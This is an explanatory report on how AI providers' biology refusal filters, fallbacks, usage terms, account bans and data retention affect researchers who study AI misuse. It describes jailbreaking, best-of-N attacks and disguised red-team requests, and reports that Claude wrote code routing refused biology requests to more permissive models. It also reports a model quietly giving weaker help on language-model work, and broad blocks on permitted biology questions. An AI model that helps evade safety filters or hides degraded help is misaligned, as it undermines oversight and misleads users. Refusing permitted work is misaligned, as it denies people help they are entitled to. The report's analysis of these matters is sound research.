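# How AI providers' refusal policies affect researchers who study AI misuse

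## Who studies AI misuse, and how a model provider can block them

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, forbid requests that could help someone do serious harm, and they use automated systems to block many of them. Biological weapons are a central worry, since a virus released on purpose could spread far beyond its first target. The same rules and systems also block some misuse researchers, who study how people could use AI to cause harm and try to measure or reduce that risk. Some of these researchers have to ask a model dangerous questions as part of a test, while others only want help with documents that mention dangerous subjects.

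Suppose an analyst at a policy institute has to tell a ministry whether AI models make a known biological threat easier to carry out. She gives a commercial model a published history of a past attack and asks which stages would defeat a beginner, and whether advice from a chatbot would change that. She gets a refusal, meaning either the model declines to answer or a separate filter blocks her request. A biodefence writer had a similar experience in June 2026. The writer's newsletter, *Five Things* (2026), reported that Anthropic's new model Claude Fable 5 would not answer any questions about biology, and gave an example from the writer's own use.

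### What each kind of work needs from a model

The risk analyst estimates the likelihood and severity of the harm that access to an AI model could add. Agrawal, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a confident answer about biological risk requires both a sound threat model, which describes how AI could raise the risk, and a robust way to test it. Analysts need dangerous output mostly for the testing.

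A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, not what it is willing to do. One common form is a set of hard questions with a human baseline. The biosecurity group SecureBio designed such a test for troubleshooting in virology laboratories. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that Claude went from below world-class experts to comfortably above them within a year. The evaluator needs full technical answers, because if a model declines half the questions, its score will understate its knowledge.

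Uplift is how much better someone does a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools. Researchers can measure it without getting dangerous output from the model by testing people on safe procedures in place of dangerous ones. In 2024 Anthropic asked eight people to carry out basic biology lab protocols, some with Claude and others with only the internet, and compared the results. It saw no evidence of uplift, though everyone did surprisingly well and the group was far too small to settle the question.

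Other trials are done only on paper. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described an early one with biology experts and students, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. In Anthropic's later trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric, and the people with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it calls such trials imperfect proxies because a written plan doesn't test access to materials, persistence or laboratory skill. Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure the most the model could do. An outsider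 with an ordinary account could not repeat the experiment, because participants would run into refusals and the results would reflect the safeguards as much as the model's abilities.

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it produce the harm it is meant to prevent. Developers hire outside specialists to do this. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, said that a chatbot had told him how to alter a pathogen to resist treatment; the company then added safeguards that he thought insufficient, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), which cites a New York Times report. Most expert red-teamers cannot judge how harmful a biological answer is, and most biologists have no practice in breaking models, so OpenAI pairs them for its most sophisticated tests, according to its *Preparing for future AI capabilities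 in biology* (2025).

Red-teamers have to send dangerous requests, but a refusal is still a useful result for them. For *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio gave 52 models two sets of questions, one that a model should decline and one that it should always answer, and counted the refusals in each. On the dangerous set, the least cautious model refused under 10% of the questions and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Because the study measured refusals, blocked answers did not harm it, but losing the account would have.

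Analysts who assess threats for governments study who might attempt an attack, by what route, and where AI would help. Much of their work concerns intentions and programmes rather than laboratory methods. For example, the US Intelligence Community judged in its 2026 Annual Threat Assessment that several states likely maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) notes. These analysts have to write about pathogens and weapons regularly but seldom need a working protocol. Governments that do need to see what a model can produce may have separate access. Anthropic, for instance, lets the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release.

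Other misuse research is desk work, such as writing analysis code, reviewing literature and grading answers. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, examined the developers' tests from outside. *Review of the CB risk determination* (2026) examined Anthropic's chemical and biological findings on Claude Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to develop new evaluations with third parties. Such work discusses danger without adding instructions for causing harm. Grading is harder to distinguish from misuse. A researcher who asks a model to score a trial participant's plan wants only a number back, but she has to paste in the plan, so a filter that reads inputs receives the same text that an attacker might send.

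The risk that a model will refuse desk work depends on what triggers its refusals. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 legitimate analyses adapted from published papers and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. According to LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, refusals depended on a request's wording rather than its underlying biology, so flagged keywords could get a routine task refused while a hazard inside a protein structure file went unnoticed. The tasks came from ordinary biology, but if the pattern carries over to misuse research, a literature review on bioterrorism is more likely to be refused than its content warrants, because its subject requires those keywords.

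### Ordinary biologists make most of the complaints

Most published complaints about these blocks come from people who do not study misuse. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, an academic who uses the company's models for genomics, teaching and laboratory planning objects that the blocks cannot distinguish ordinary research from a real threat. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes how its writer got little help from one model and then designed parts of a vaccine with DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026), drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that Claude's restrictions also blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

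Biologists can be blocked because so much of their field is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both good and harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. Live vaccines are similar, since their makers must grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against.

A false positive is a legitimate request that a safeguard blocks. For example, a filter might misclassify a patient's question about a blood test result as hazardous biology and block it. Such errors can be common. Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 set-ups and found that refusal rates for legitimate tasks ranged from 7% to 74%.

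Anthropic counts false positives more narrowly, as cases where the filter fires on content outside its restricted scope. By that definition, a filter that blocks a red-teamer's request for weapons advice has worked correctly, even if her purpose is honest. Filters with fewer such errors would therefore help the patient, many biologists and probably the policy analyst, but not the researcher running an uplift trial, who really is asking for restricted content. Evidence about biologists' lost time can't be assumed to apply to her.

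### One request, from the contract to the account

The industry calls its protective measures mitigations or safeguards, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) treats the two words as synonyms. The analyst's question has to get past several of these safeguards.

Before a researcher types anything, she has accepted the provider's terms of service, which include a usage policy listing forbidden uses. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains that breaching the policy breaches the terms, so the company can close her account or sue. She sees no message at this point and has no decision to appeal, but the contract affects what researchers dare to try. From informal discussions with colleagues who test AI systems, Longpre and colleagues report that some researchers choose milder attacks to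 study because they cannot predict how the company will react. This testimony comes from people who wanted the rules changed, though they are at least misuse researchers rather than biologists in general.

The model itself may also decline a request because its developer trained it to. OpenAI trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests and to answer dual-use requests from the general public with high-level insight but without practical detail. The analyst sees ordinary text, either a polite refusal or a vague answer. The vague answer is harder to deal with, since she may not realise that the model could have given more detail. She can rephrase her request or rate the response, but neither starts an appeal.

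A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers, may also block those in a restricted category. When it does so on Anthropic's programming interface, the analyst's software receives a normal response with a refusal marker, a category and a short explanation, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Her category would be "bio", which Anthropic says beneficial life-science work can also trigger. If the block comes partway through an answer, she should discard the partial text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns that she will get more refusals if she continues without removing or rewording the turn that triggered the block. Anthropic charges for biology refusals even when no text has come back, as a measure against people who try to get round the safeguards at scale, and says that it measures few false positives in this category.

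On OpenAI's products, she may see a notice that an additional check is running, and then either the answer or nothing. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* advises users to focus a biology request on "safety, prevention, analysis, or risk mitigation" and to omit unnecessary procedural detail. Her question already fits that description. OpenAI has no formal appeal for a single block, but she can press the thumbs-down button or, if clearly benign requests keep failing, send Support the exact message and a redacted description of the task. An earlier version of OpenAI's advice also said that feedback does not immediately lift checks on the account.

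Sometimes the provider sends a blocked request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Fable 5 users who ask about virology or toxicology get their answer from Claude Opus 5. Developers who use Anthropic's programming interface have to switch the fallback on, and the response then names the model that wrote it. After one fallback, later turns in the conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour. A biologist may find this better than no answer, but an evaluator who overlooks the model's name will credit one model with another's answers. Users can try another model, or apply for a programme with looser limits where one exists. OpenAI has also used fallbacks in cybersecurity, and its *Cyber Safety* says affected GPT-5.3-Codex users can regain access by joining a scheme for trusted users.

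Testers have long had trouble working out which of these mechanisms stopped them. In 2024 Longpre and colleagues complained that outsiders could not tell whether a filter, the model or the user interface had cut an answer off. Anthropic's refusal marker now separates the classifier's blocks from the model's own, but only if every limit is visible. In June 2026, Fable 5 was found to have been giving weaker help, without notice, on requests related to building frontier language models. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible after an outcry. *Five Things* says that biology questions were secretly limited in the same way, but the company's statement, which Willison quotes and which is better evidence, covers only the development of language models.

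The last layer of blocking applies to accounts rather than single requests. OpenAI monitors its products for suspicious biology-related activity and sends it to automated review and, when needed, to human reviewers, who can suspend the user and, in egregious cases, notify the police. Under the policy for business customers in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets an error and a warning email; if it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. A red-teamer at a university may therefore cause her colleagues to lose access too. Customers can reduce this risk by attaching an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI block one person instead of the whole organisation, but OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier.

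Users can appeal action taken against their accounts. OpenAI includes an appeal link in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures, and promises to review appeals but not to restore access. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that banned users can log in and fill out a form, that users who have received a warning should send an email, and that replies are slow. This is some improvement on 2024, when Longpre and colleagues cited researchers who had lost accounts with no warning, reason or chance to appeal. The improvement may not be large, since a developer's post, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs, and billing separately*, puts the success rate of appeals against Anthropic's bans at roughly 3.3%. That figure is second-hand and covers every kind of violation, so the rate for misuse researchers is unknown.

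Reviewers can close an account without proof of bad intent. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have aided weapons development and said it had banned accounts, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company did not know whether the people involved wanted a weapon. But they had bypassed its geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work, which was enough for a ban, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Red-teamers often disguise their purpose too, because an attacker would. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass its safeguards among the reasons for a warning.

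## What the providers' terms forbid and how the wording has changed

A red-teamer who disguises a request breaks the provider's usage policy, which forms part of contracts such as Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). OpenAI and Anthropic each issued a new version of their policy in autumn 2026. Both companies ban weapons work and attempts to get around safeguards, but they differ in how much research they allow.

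### The current clauses

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November 2026, has a single line on weapons, which bars customers from using the company's services to develop, procure or use them, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, effective from 12 November 2026, is much more detailed. Users may not design, synthesise, acquire, test or plan to deploy a biological or chemical weapon. They also may not modify, design or test a biological or chemical agent to change its lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures.

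The rule on agents mentions neither a weapon nor an intention to harm. Read literally, it covers a vaccine developer who weakens a virus as well as an attacker who strengthens one, because both adjust the virus's virulence. Anthropic placed the rule under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons" and may well apply it more narrowly, but there is no written exception for the vaccine developer.

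| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans design, production, acquisition, testing and planned deployment, plus work that changes how dangerous an agent is |
| Getting round safeguards | Bans it | Bans it without prior authorisation |
| Safety testing | Bans it if "unsolicited" | No separate clause |
| Automated probing | No separate clause | No ban on automated requests as such; bans multiple accounts that serve to avoid detection |
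| Unsupported regions | No clause in the usage policy | Bans access from them, and giving access to people there |
| Data retention | No clause in the usage policy | A separate rule sets 30 days by default for the most capable models |
| Exceptions for research | Allows evaluation and benchmarking within limits; may grant approved partners an exception | Allows authorised security research on computer systems; no exception for weapons |

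Other sections of the same Anthropic policy do include research exceptions. The section on computer attacks allows security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test, and the section on surveillance allows journalism and authorised security research. The weapons section has no such exception. This may be because a server's owner can consent to an attack on it, but nobody can consent on behalf of everyone a pathogen might infect.

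Anthropic and OpenAI both ban jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model drops its restrictions. Anthropic allows it with prior authorisation. OpenAI may exempt a particular partner from some of its rules, for a particular use, after considering who the partner is, what it proposes, which safeguards apply and what it will commit to. The only example OpenAI gives concerns national security, intelligence and law enforcement, and its policy includes no application form for researchers and no deadline for a reply. Neither company's usage policy contains the standing protection for good-faith testers that Longpre and colleagues called for after surveying seven developers' policies in 2024.

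OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" without defining it. On a plain reading, a tester breaks this rule by running any safety test OpenAI didn't ask for, even if she never gets past a safeguard.

Automation causes fewer problems, because neither usage policy has a general ban on automated requests. An evaluator may send a thousand questions by script. But Anthropic does ban creating several accounts to avoid detection or get around its guardrails, which a red-teamer might want to do to imitate real attackers.

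Anthropic publishes a separate list of exceptions, *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), but as of March 2026 it covered only selected government customers, so it is of little use to researchers outside government. Those customers could, for example, use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but they were still banned from using it to design or use weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier for less dangerous models in the company's risk framework. Private agreements evidently go further, since US and British government institutes test Anthropic's models before release.

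### Revisions since 2024

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (June 2024) had one general line on weapons. It barred users from producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to cause harm, and did not mention biology. The policy already banned jailbreaking unless Anthropic had approved the use.

Anthropic announced a revision of its usage policy on 15 August 2025, and it took effect on 15 September. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) described a new section on computer attacks and looser rules on political content, but did not mention the rewritten weapons clause. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude*, an Italian news report, compared the two versions and pointed out that the new one named biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fuller wording, available on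 ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, barred users from synthesising or otherwise developing such weapons or their precursors, "including modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures". The earlier ban on weapons presumably already covered biological ones, so the revision clarified the ban more than it extended it.

For researchers who write for policymakers, the political change probably mattered more. Anthropic's 2024 rules barred users from lobbying officials on "legislative, regulatory, or policy matters", which could have covered a biosecurity brief that urged a regulator to act. Anthropic later narrowed the restrictions to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting, saying users had told it that the blanket approach was limiting legitimate policy research. OpenAI banned lobbying in its *Usage policies* (2025) and still does, under a heading about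 manipulating and deceiving people.

According to OpenAI's changelog, the company added guidance for particular services in January 2024, and in January 2025 it clarified what the law prohibits. On 29 October 2025 it adopted one set of policies for all its products. OpenAI gave users a month's notice of the next revision, dated 21 October 2026. *We're updating our Usage Policies* presents much of this revision as a clarification of existing rules, but two parts could affect misuse researchers. Anyone who uses the models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes must get OpenAI's approval. There is also a detailed ban on using outputs to train substitutes for OpenAI's models, which applies even if someone later uses the outputs of an evaluation in this way. The ban on unsolicited safety testing is probably older, because the changelog does not list it among the 2026 changes,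 but the entries are too brief to date it.

Anthropic changed its weapons clause more in November 2026 than in 2025. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* highlighted the new rules on weapons software and on arming drones. For biologists, the larger change is the separate rule on agents. The earlier wording covered modifications that helped a weapon evade detection or treatment. The new rule also covers modifications affecting lethality, transmissibility, virulence and environmental persistence, and no longer ties the modification to a weapon.

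Anthropic also lowered the threshold for acting against a user. In 2024 it reserved the right to throttle, suspend or end access if it learned that someone had violated the policy, but it may now do so if it only suspects a violation. It also added warnings to its list of responses, a change that ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates to the November revision. Misuse researchers' requests often look suspicious because of their subject, so a rule based on suspicion puts these researchers at greater risk of such action than most users.

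The same revision banned sustained and needless cruelty towards Anthropic's models. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*, the company said the ban does not apply to "model testing and research". The only basis for this exemption in the policy itself is the word "needless", so a red-teamer who badgers a model for hours has to rely on the company's explanation.

### Regional rules

In 2024 Anthropic barred users from giving people in unsupported locations access to Claude. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks as the grounds for its regional limits. Some companies had avoided those limits through subsidiaries in other countries, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to organisations, wherever they operate, that are controlled by companies in unsupported regions. Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic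 bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that the ban covers organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by such companies, and gives China as an example of an unsupported region. The November 2026 revision restated the rule.

The rule has no exception for research. A London biosecurity laboratory owned by a Chinese company cannot use Claude. A European researcher who shares her login with a co-author in Beijing also breaks the policy, even if they only use Claude to edit a paper.

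A government can also cut off access without any change to the contract. In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign users from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 within days of their release. Anthropic had no immediate way to check who was foreign, so it withdrew both models, as Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations with the government's approval. Researchers of any nationality who were evaluating either model when it was withdrawn would have had to stop.

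### Why data retention matters to misuse researchers

Some organisations use Claude under an arrangement called zero data retention, in which Anthropic does not keep their requests or the model's answers. On 9 June 2026 the company withdrew this option for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed two, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and set a minimum storage period of 30 days on every platform that offered them. Nothing changed for people with ordinary consumer accounts, because Anthropic was already storing their conversations.

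Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. Red-teamers can use the same technique to measure how robust a safeguard is, so monitoring designed to detect attackers is likely to detect them too.

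By default, Anthropic employees cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags a conversation as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic says flagged cases are rare, and for most customers they probably are. But a misuse researcher's material is much more likely to be flagged, so the people with the most sensitive data have the weakest assurance that Anthropic will delete it on time or that no reviewer will read it. A researcher may have test questions that would lose their value if leaked, attack plans written by trial participants who were promised confidentiality, or documents a government gave her on condition that she not share them. Anthropic says it keeps the data for safety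 work, but a confidentiality promise or a government's condition can forbid sharing for any purpose.

Anthropic eased the rule in September 2026. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, healthcare, law and the public sector. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models* adds that automated monitoring continues under the new arrangement, and that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy the month before. Customer-controlled storage would help a researcher whose documents must stay on her institution's systems, but not one whose agreement also forbids outside monitoring.

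The relief is narrower for the Mythos models, which have fewer biology safeguards than Fable and would therefore be more useful for studying misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* still has 30-day retention by default. Until the new storage system arrives, only eligible members of the company's Cyber Verification Program who already had zero retention can keep it. Members of its Life Sciences Verification Program get no such exception.

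An organisation can turn on data retention for one workspace and keep zero retention in its others, as Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* describes. A research group could therefore run its published test questions on a covered model and keep confidential material on an older one, but it would not learn how the newer model handles that material.

### Three projects under the two contracts

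Anthropic's terms allow the analyst from the policy institute to ask her question about a past attack, because she is not designing, making, acquiring or testing a weapon, or planning to use one. OpenAI's weapons rule does not forbid the question either, but she might need OpenAI's approval first if her work has a national security purpose. A paper for a health ministry is probably ordinary policy work, while one for a defence ministry could count as national security, and OpenAI does not define the boundary. If the institute later campaigned for a new law, OpenAI's ban on lobbying could also apply.

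A university group might plan a capability evaluation with 300 questions about virology laboratory work. OpenAI allows "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission is in the part of the policy about training other models, and it does not lift the other bans. If OpenAI regards a test of dangerous knowledge as safety testing, the group needs an invitation.

Anthropic has no rule for or against evaluations, so whether one is allowed depends on what the researchers ask the model. They may ask why a cell culture failed. Asking the model to redesign a virus so that it spreads more easily falls under the ban on modifying biological agents, even if the researchers only want to score the response. An uplift trial in which volunteers use Claude to plan the release of a pathogen has the same problem, because Anthropic bans planning the deployment of a biological weapon and makes no exception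 for simulated plans. A group that built its own website for volunteers to use OpenAI's models might need OpenAI's approval, because the site might count as a service that gives third parties direct access to the models.

The terms also restrict what the group can do with the answers afterwards. Anthropic forbids using them to train an AI model without its authorisation, which would rule out training even a small automatic grader on Claude's answers. OpenAI's ban applies only to training substitutes for its own models and services, but it also covers the use of labels and scores. If the group gave its graded answers to a rival developer for training, it could break OpenAI's rules without training anything itself.

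A test of safeguards is the clearest case. A doctoral student who wants to measure how often a filter misses dangerous biology requests disguised as homework would need prior approval from both OpenAI and Anthropic. If she instead counted refusals of undisguised requests, as SecureBio did in its BioTIER study, OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing would still apply. Anthropic's wording is open to argument. She would not be bypassing a safeguard, but the company gives "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs" as an example of bypassing its guardrails. Only Anthropic can settle this, so she would be wise to ask first.

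### When the filter changes and the contract does not

A filter can stop work that the contract allows. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Fable 5 came out in June 2026 with a broad block on biology questions, although the weapons clause that ConductAtlas recorded in March was about developing weapons. The filter could therefore block a student's textbook question about viruses even though asking it broke no rule.

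A provider's terms can also change without a change in the model's behaviour. After OpenAI rewrote its policy in October 2025, viral posts claimed that it had banned medical and legal advice. OpenAI executives said the model's behaviour had not changed, according to a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Health and Legal Responses Are Unchanged After Policy Rewrite*. The dispute was not about biology, but it shows why researchers cannot infer from new wording alone that a model will refuse requests it used to answer.

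Providers give researchers more warning of changes to their terms than of changes to their filters. Anthropic gave a month's notice of new terms in 2025, and OpenAI did the same in 2026. Both link to earlier versions of their policies, so a researcher can check which rules applied when she ran a test. Filters are harder to track because a provider can limit a model without telling users, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's help on developing language models. If a filter changes during a test that runs for several weeks, the results can change even if every request complies with the terms.

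The announcements and press reports about these revisions mention no misuse study that ended solely because the terms changed. Enforcement figures do not show whether this has happened either. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, but that total covers violations of every kind and does not show how many of the users were researchers.

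## The case for blocking broadly

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost every question about biology, although its usage policy allowed most of them. The company knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions. It accepted this based on the usual argument for broad blocking, that one person who starts an epidemic could do more harm than a very large number of needless refusals.

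### Why a stated purpose counts for little

A patient whose question about a blood test is refused can ask a doctor or try another model, but nobody can recall a virus once it has spread. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed AI meaningfully raises the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will do so within two to three years. The experts worried most about pandemics, and about AI making weapons easier for less skilled attackers to develop. These are opinions, and the 70% includes both experts who think AI already raises the risk and experts who expect it to soon.

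Asking users what they want does not solve the problem, because in biology the same request can serve opposite purposes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that an openly malicious request often comes from an unsophisticated attacker, while a capable one makes the work look like ordinary science. Even the user may not know the real purpose. The Soviet programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers in an effort to build biological weapons, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, so they might have sincerely told a chatbot that their work was harmless.

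Claiming to be a researcher is the easiest disguise for an attacker because it takes only one sentence. The claim is evidence of honesty only if honest users make it more often than attackers do. If both groups make it equally often, the provider learns nothing from it. If every attacker makes it but only one honest user in ten does, the claim multiplies the odds that a request comes from an attacker by ten.

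This is especially hard on misuse researchers. An analyst can truthfully write that she wants to know whether a model would help a terrorist, but a terrorist can write the same thing. She could offer a letter from her employer or a list of publications, but a filter with access only to the conversation cannot verify either.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing it largely because it felt more confident in its guardrails. The guardrails blocked requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and in most cases a less powerful model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. A report in Fortune (2026) the next day contrasted this switch, which users could see, with the hidden limit on help with AI development.

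In August, Anthropic explained that it designed the filter around a scale of biology requests that runs from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use work in between. No filter sorts requests perfectly, so one that started blocking exactly where dual-use work begins would miss some dangerous requests. Anthropic therefore adds a safety margin by also blocking some requests that are very likely harmless. At launch, this margin covered most of the benign end of the scale.

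According to Anthropic, the alternative to a broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise one. Programmers and lawyers would then have had to wait, even though they didn't plan to ask about biology. The broad filter put the burden of caution on people who did have biology questions, so that everyone else could use the model earlier. Anthropic also benefited, because it could sell the model sooner.

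An anonymous biologist attacked the policy in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post published in June. The biologist complained that the guardrails blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework, and suspected that a past interest in biology might be enough to get every query refused. The biologist also accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk while showing little public evidence of competence in biology, but worried more that governments would require the same guardrails on every new model and slow the discovery of treatments. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) raised a similar concern about slowing science, but also reported that a team at the research organisation RAND was studying how AI agents could lower the expertise needed to make a bioweapon.

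Anthropic spent several weeks revising the classifier. It first added detailed exceptions for benign uses to the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training examples from the revised rules, retrained the classifier on them, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research.

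The company announced the new version on 7 August and said biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its testing. Users should now find it much easier to get help with lab results, symptoms and school biology, and health professionals should get more help with clinical tasks. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* called the change a careful bet.

The 85% figure comes from Anthropic and counts all biology fallbacks, whether or not the block was a mistake, so it does not show how many of the remaining blocks are errors. Anthropic's announcement also gave no rate for dangerous requests that the new filter misses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the narrower margin reduced safety.

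Fable 5 still redirects requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, now to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and it offers life scientists looser safeguards on some other models through its Life Sciences Verification Program. A misuse researcher who needs to test Fable 5's own knowledge of virology gained almost nothing from the August update. The policy analyst may have gained something, since discussing the history of an attack is closer to education than to laboratory work, but Anthropic did not list policy analysis among the newly permitted uses.

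On a help page that also covers the newer Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes the blocks as "intentionally broad" and warns that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier conversations. If the analyst attaches a technical report on a past attack and asks for a list of its authors, the attachment alone can still get her request blocked.

### The September 2026 misuse report

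A month after loosening the filter, Anthropic published evidence that biologists had disguised their use of its models. Its misuse report covered accounts it had acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. The report detailed the five biology cases, in which users had evaded the company's regional restrictions and disguised their work. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

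One investigation began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The applicants wanted to study changes that could help the virus spread or evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work would take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. The platform's developer had set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to a competitor's model instead.

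Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Claude later wrote much of the code that steered biology requests to more permissive models, because the developer had described the job as reducing excessive refusals. It also helped edit later documents from the chikungunya project. The filter had blocked the original request, but the research continued and the people involved kept using Claude.

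The bird flu case is better evidence that blocking works. A researcher outside the US exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over weeks of planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers robustly block such content on its stronger models, so all of the messages went to two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help and far less uplift than a stronger model would have. If the company's own estimate is right, blocking could reduce harm even when a researcher keeps trying.

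The filters let most of the other work through. A customer of an account reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifier allowed it because the project aimed to weaken a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen one. Another user built an atlas of animal venoms to search for painkillers and other drugs, but the atlas could also have helped someone find paralysing agents. A third redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them vaguely in progress reports.

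Anthropic says its classifier let the venom and toxin work through largely by design, because the company had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these users were experts studying new compounds. A broader filter could have caught these users, but it would also have blocked drug developers who do the same kind of work.

The company described the people involved as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It did not claim to have caught anyone building a weapon. It said that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical areas, and that it saw the cases as evidence of evasion by state-linked researchers rather than of an imminent threat. In a separate 30-day sweep of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable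 dual-use potential.

None of the biology cases involved Fable 5, so they are not evidence that its much broader block worked. In four of the five, the discovery or ban came in May, before the model's release. Anthropic also recommended filters for the most dangerous content together with trusted access for legitimate users, rather than permanent blocking for everyone, because a filter alone cannot prevent the harms of dual-use biology while allowing its benefits. By this reasoning, broad blocking is the right default for unverified users.

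### How sceptics read the cases

Reuters, in an article carried by Business Standard, reported that the findings "met some skepticism". Much of the skepticism concerned whether the research was suspicious at all. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that all the pathogens involved are endemic somewhere and threaten public health today, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. A military institute's involvement does not prove an offensive purpose either, since the US military also studies infectious diseases to protect its troops. To judge whether a project belongs to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

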